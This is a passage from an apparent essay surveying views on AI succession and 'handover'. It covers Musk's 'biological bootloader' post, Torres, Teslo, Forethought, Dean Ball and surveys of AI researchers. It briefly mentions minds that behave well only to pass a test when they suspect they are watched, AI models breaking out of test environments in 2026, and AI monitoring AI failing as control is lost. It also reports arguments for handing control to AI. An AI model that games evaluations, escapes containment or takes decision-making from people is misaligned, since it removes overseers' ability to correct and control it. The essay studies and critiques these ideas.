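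Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought some unaligned machines might be good successors. His suggestion starts from the golden rule. If we had power over aliens who would have treated us generously in the reverse situation, we would have some reason to be generous to them, even if their tastes were not ours. Similarly, people could in principle evolve minds inside a simulation, watch how those minds treated others at their mercy, and release only the ones that behaved as we would have wished. He presented this as a strange idea worth studying, and thought it might matter a great deal if a good successor turned out to be easier to build than an obedient machine.

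The idea improves on Faggella's two qualities because it tests how a machine treats those weaker than itself, which is what we would most like to know. But it works only if the minds in the simulation do not realise that someone is watching. Cleverer minds are more likely to suspect this, and a selfish mind that did would behave well to pass the test. Even if the machines' good behaviour were sincere, it might not last after they had redesigned themselves a few hundred times, the problem that de Garis raised in 1990.

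All this assumes that developers can choose what a machine will value. The break-outs and intrusions by AI models in 2026 cast doubt on this, because the developers had not wanted them. These incidents are strictly evidence about obedience, and a worthy successor might not be obedient. But it is easier to check whether a model stays inside a test environment than whether it will be kind over the next thousand years, so a company that cannot be sure its model will stay inside has no good basis for confidence that it will be kind.

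Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak thinks this will fail on the current path and people will quickly lose control. The plan would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set one. This should worry defenders of conditional succession as much as anyone, because if people lose control before they can tell a worthy machine from an unworthy one, the most powerful machine at the time will take over, whether or not it is worthy.

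### Musk's bootloader

Elon Musk, who had once quarrelled with Larry Page over machine successors, reopened the argument on 5 October 2026 with a post that called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that runs when someone switches on a computer, loads the operating system and hands over control to it. Arena's *The Silicon Man* gives Musk's earlier uses of the word. In August 2014 he hoped that "we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that it was unfortunately increasingly probable that we are. In April 2025 he wrote that this increasingly appeared to be true.

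*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off the mask and burned it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, read Musk as saying that we are building a successor species.

Ball's reading is closest to Musk's words. Musk plainly expects supersession, but he did not say that people should disappear, and he called the spread of superintelligence *a* success condition, which leaves room for others. His bootloader metaphor doesn't imply that people should disappear either, since an ordinary bootloader stays on the disk after it has done its job, until the next time it is needed.

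His other remarks that autumn suggest the same. According to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that it was hard to imagine humans staying in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, "so I hope the AI is nice to us". Fredkin had said much the same about a machine a million times smarter than its owner. On 1 December, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), Musk said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both thrive. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) notes that he has continued to warn about the risks of AI.

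Marcus and Miller therefore claim more than the post supports, but their alarm is understandable. Musk's attitude changed between 2014 and 2026, but his forecast did not. He used to hope that we were not a bootloader, and he has now described what success would mean for one. According to Ekonomist's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*, he has also said that if there were a button to stop AI, nobody should press it. He expects us to lose control of AI, hopes it will be kind and would not stop it, so he is accepting a good deal of risk that humanity will end, even if he may not want that.

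Other people use his word with fewer reservations. In *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis suggests that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that our purpose may be to make our successors. Evolution has no purposes, so it cannot have given us this one. Even if it had, we could decline to pursue it, just as people use contraception despite having evolved to reproduce.

### Who counts as a successionist?

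The journalist Sigal Samuel brought the view to a wide audience in Vox, and the statistician Olle Häggström wrote an essay about those who welcome the end of humanity. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) gives Samuel's definition of successionists as people who think that AI is "our rightful heir" and may become our moral superior. By this definition, they therefore think it wrong to keep the machines down, or even to align them with human values, and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct.

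That description includes a bad argument. Nobody can know that a machine that does not exist yet would be morally better than we are, and until somebody can, giving it decent values is the best protection anyone has. If it were better than we are, making it more like us might well make it worse. But such a machine would also presumably not want to get rid of us for being its inferiors, since good people do not usually treat others that way.

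Torres, a philosopher and longstanding critic of Silicon Valley's plans for the future, thinks the word "successionist" is too narrow. Successionists in Samuel's sense want to build new beings that displace us. Many others in the industry reject this but want humans to become digital beings by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks biological humans would die out either way, so a reader who hears only about successionists will badly underestimate how many influential people favour a future without them. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, who plans to have his brain preserved and digitised, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations.

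Torres is right that the word describes only half of what Moravec believed, since he wanted uploads as well as mind children. For someone who wants to keep living in a human body, or wants her grandchildren to, it makes little difference which kind of digital being takes over.

But Torres moves too quickly from what might happen to what people want. Altman's arrangements show that he would like to survive, and Amodei said that uploading carries risks. Neither has called for biological humans to die out, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never do so in public. Torres instead relies on a prediction, arguing that coexistence is implausible because ordinary people would be useless to their superiors and would take up resources. Moravec said nearly the same thing when he called people a parasitic drag on machine societies, though Torres offers it as a warning.

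Whether ordinary humans would survive once they were no longer useful depends on whether their successors cared about them. People keep pets and support retired parents, sometimes at considerable expense, because they care about them. The difference that Torres plays down may therefore be important. An uploaded woman whose sister had stayed biological would have a reason to protect her that a newly built machine might lack, though she might not keep that reason for long if Moravec was right about how quickly uploads would change.

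### People who are resigned

Most people who expect machines to take charge do not hope for human extinction. The writer Ruxandra Teslo describes such people in *Handing over humanity* (2026). One, who builds AI at a large laboratory, told her that a benevolent machine would end up ruling everyone. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but that nobody could stop superintelligence now and he was more afraid of everyone dying. He sounded to her as though someone else had already decided what humans would be for.

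Teslo also overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she thinks few hold this view. She heard far more often about "handover", a form of supersession in which humanity survives in comfort and lets AI decide where civilisation goes.

Teslo quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote that if we built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. An essay from Forethought, a research group, argues for handing control to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. It says such AIs would probably be more virtuous than people, much better at making decisions, and fast enough to cope with an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself too quickly for human committees to keep up.

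These proposals, like Faggella's, depend heavily on their conditions. If a machine were certain to be wiser and kinder than any government, refusing its help would be rather like refusing a good doctor's. But Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that it was. Handing over a civilisation's future also differs from taking a doctor's advice, because a patient can still change doctors, while the civilisation would have no one left to appeal to. A virtuous AI might therefore choose to keep advising people rather than rule them.

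Others in the industry reject handover altogether. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has disowned it. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, Dean Ball attacked a "Silent Consensus" that the best we can hope for is machines making our decisions for us. He defended what he called human chauvinism, on the grounds that people built civilisation and should go on running it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* criticises Ball for giving his audience little idea of what human control would be good for. That seems a little harsh, because people don't normally have to say what they would do with self-government in order to keep it.

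Companies now also use the charge of favouring handover against each other. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes an Axios report that a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he believed in surrendering free will to AI, and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern the technology. The report is weak evidence of what Anthropic's employees think, because it relied on unnamed sources and on executives who were criticising Anthropic. Mowshowitz suspects that much of the criticism came from OpenAI.

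An engineer who is resigned to succession and one who approves of it may write the same code, but they would react very differently to a chance to stop. Teslo said in an interview that some of the people she met want an outside force to stop them, because they feel they cannot stop on their own. They are in the same position as the ten laboratories that would each prefer a general halt. They would presumably welcome inspectors, whereas someone who believes that machines are our rightful heirs would try to keep inspectors out.

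One attitude may turn into the other. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposes that working on AI while believing it may destroy everyone is painful, and that people will be drawn to any ideas that relieve the pain. The replacement of humanity is easier to live with if people see it as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This plausibly explains why the view might spread, but it has no bearing on whether the arguments for the view are good. The wish to stop worrying might also explain the appeal of believing that machines will never be very capable.

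### How common are these views?

Teslo's account rests on conversations during her first few weeks in the city. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises a similar impression from the journalist Jasmine Sun, who finds it troubling that prominent voices in AI cannot agree that humans should stay in control. Both writers know people in the field, but shocking remarks are easier to remember than ordinary ones, so their impressions may overstate how common such views are. Torres writes that approximately 8.3 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want digital beings to take over, but the figure is a way of saying "nearly everyone" and does not come from a survey.

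*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the best-known survey of AI researchers, but it was not designed to find out what kind of successor defenders of succession want. In it, 2,778 researchers estimated how good or bad the long-run effects of superhuman AI would be. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction given as the example. Researchers who would have welcomed extinction if the right machines survived had no clear way to say so. They might have counted it as "extremely good", but the results would not show it.

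The poll that accompanied the 2025 statement against superintelligence has a different limitation, since people can agree with the statement because they love humanity, because they distrust the companies, or because they would like a worthy successor and do not expect these companies to build one. To measure the two attitudes separately, a survey would have to ask everyone both whether they expect machines to take control and whether they would mind.
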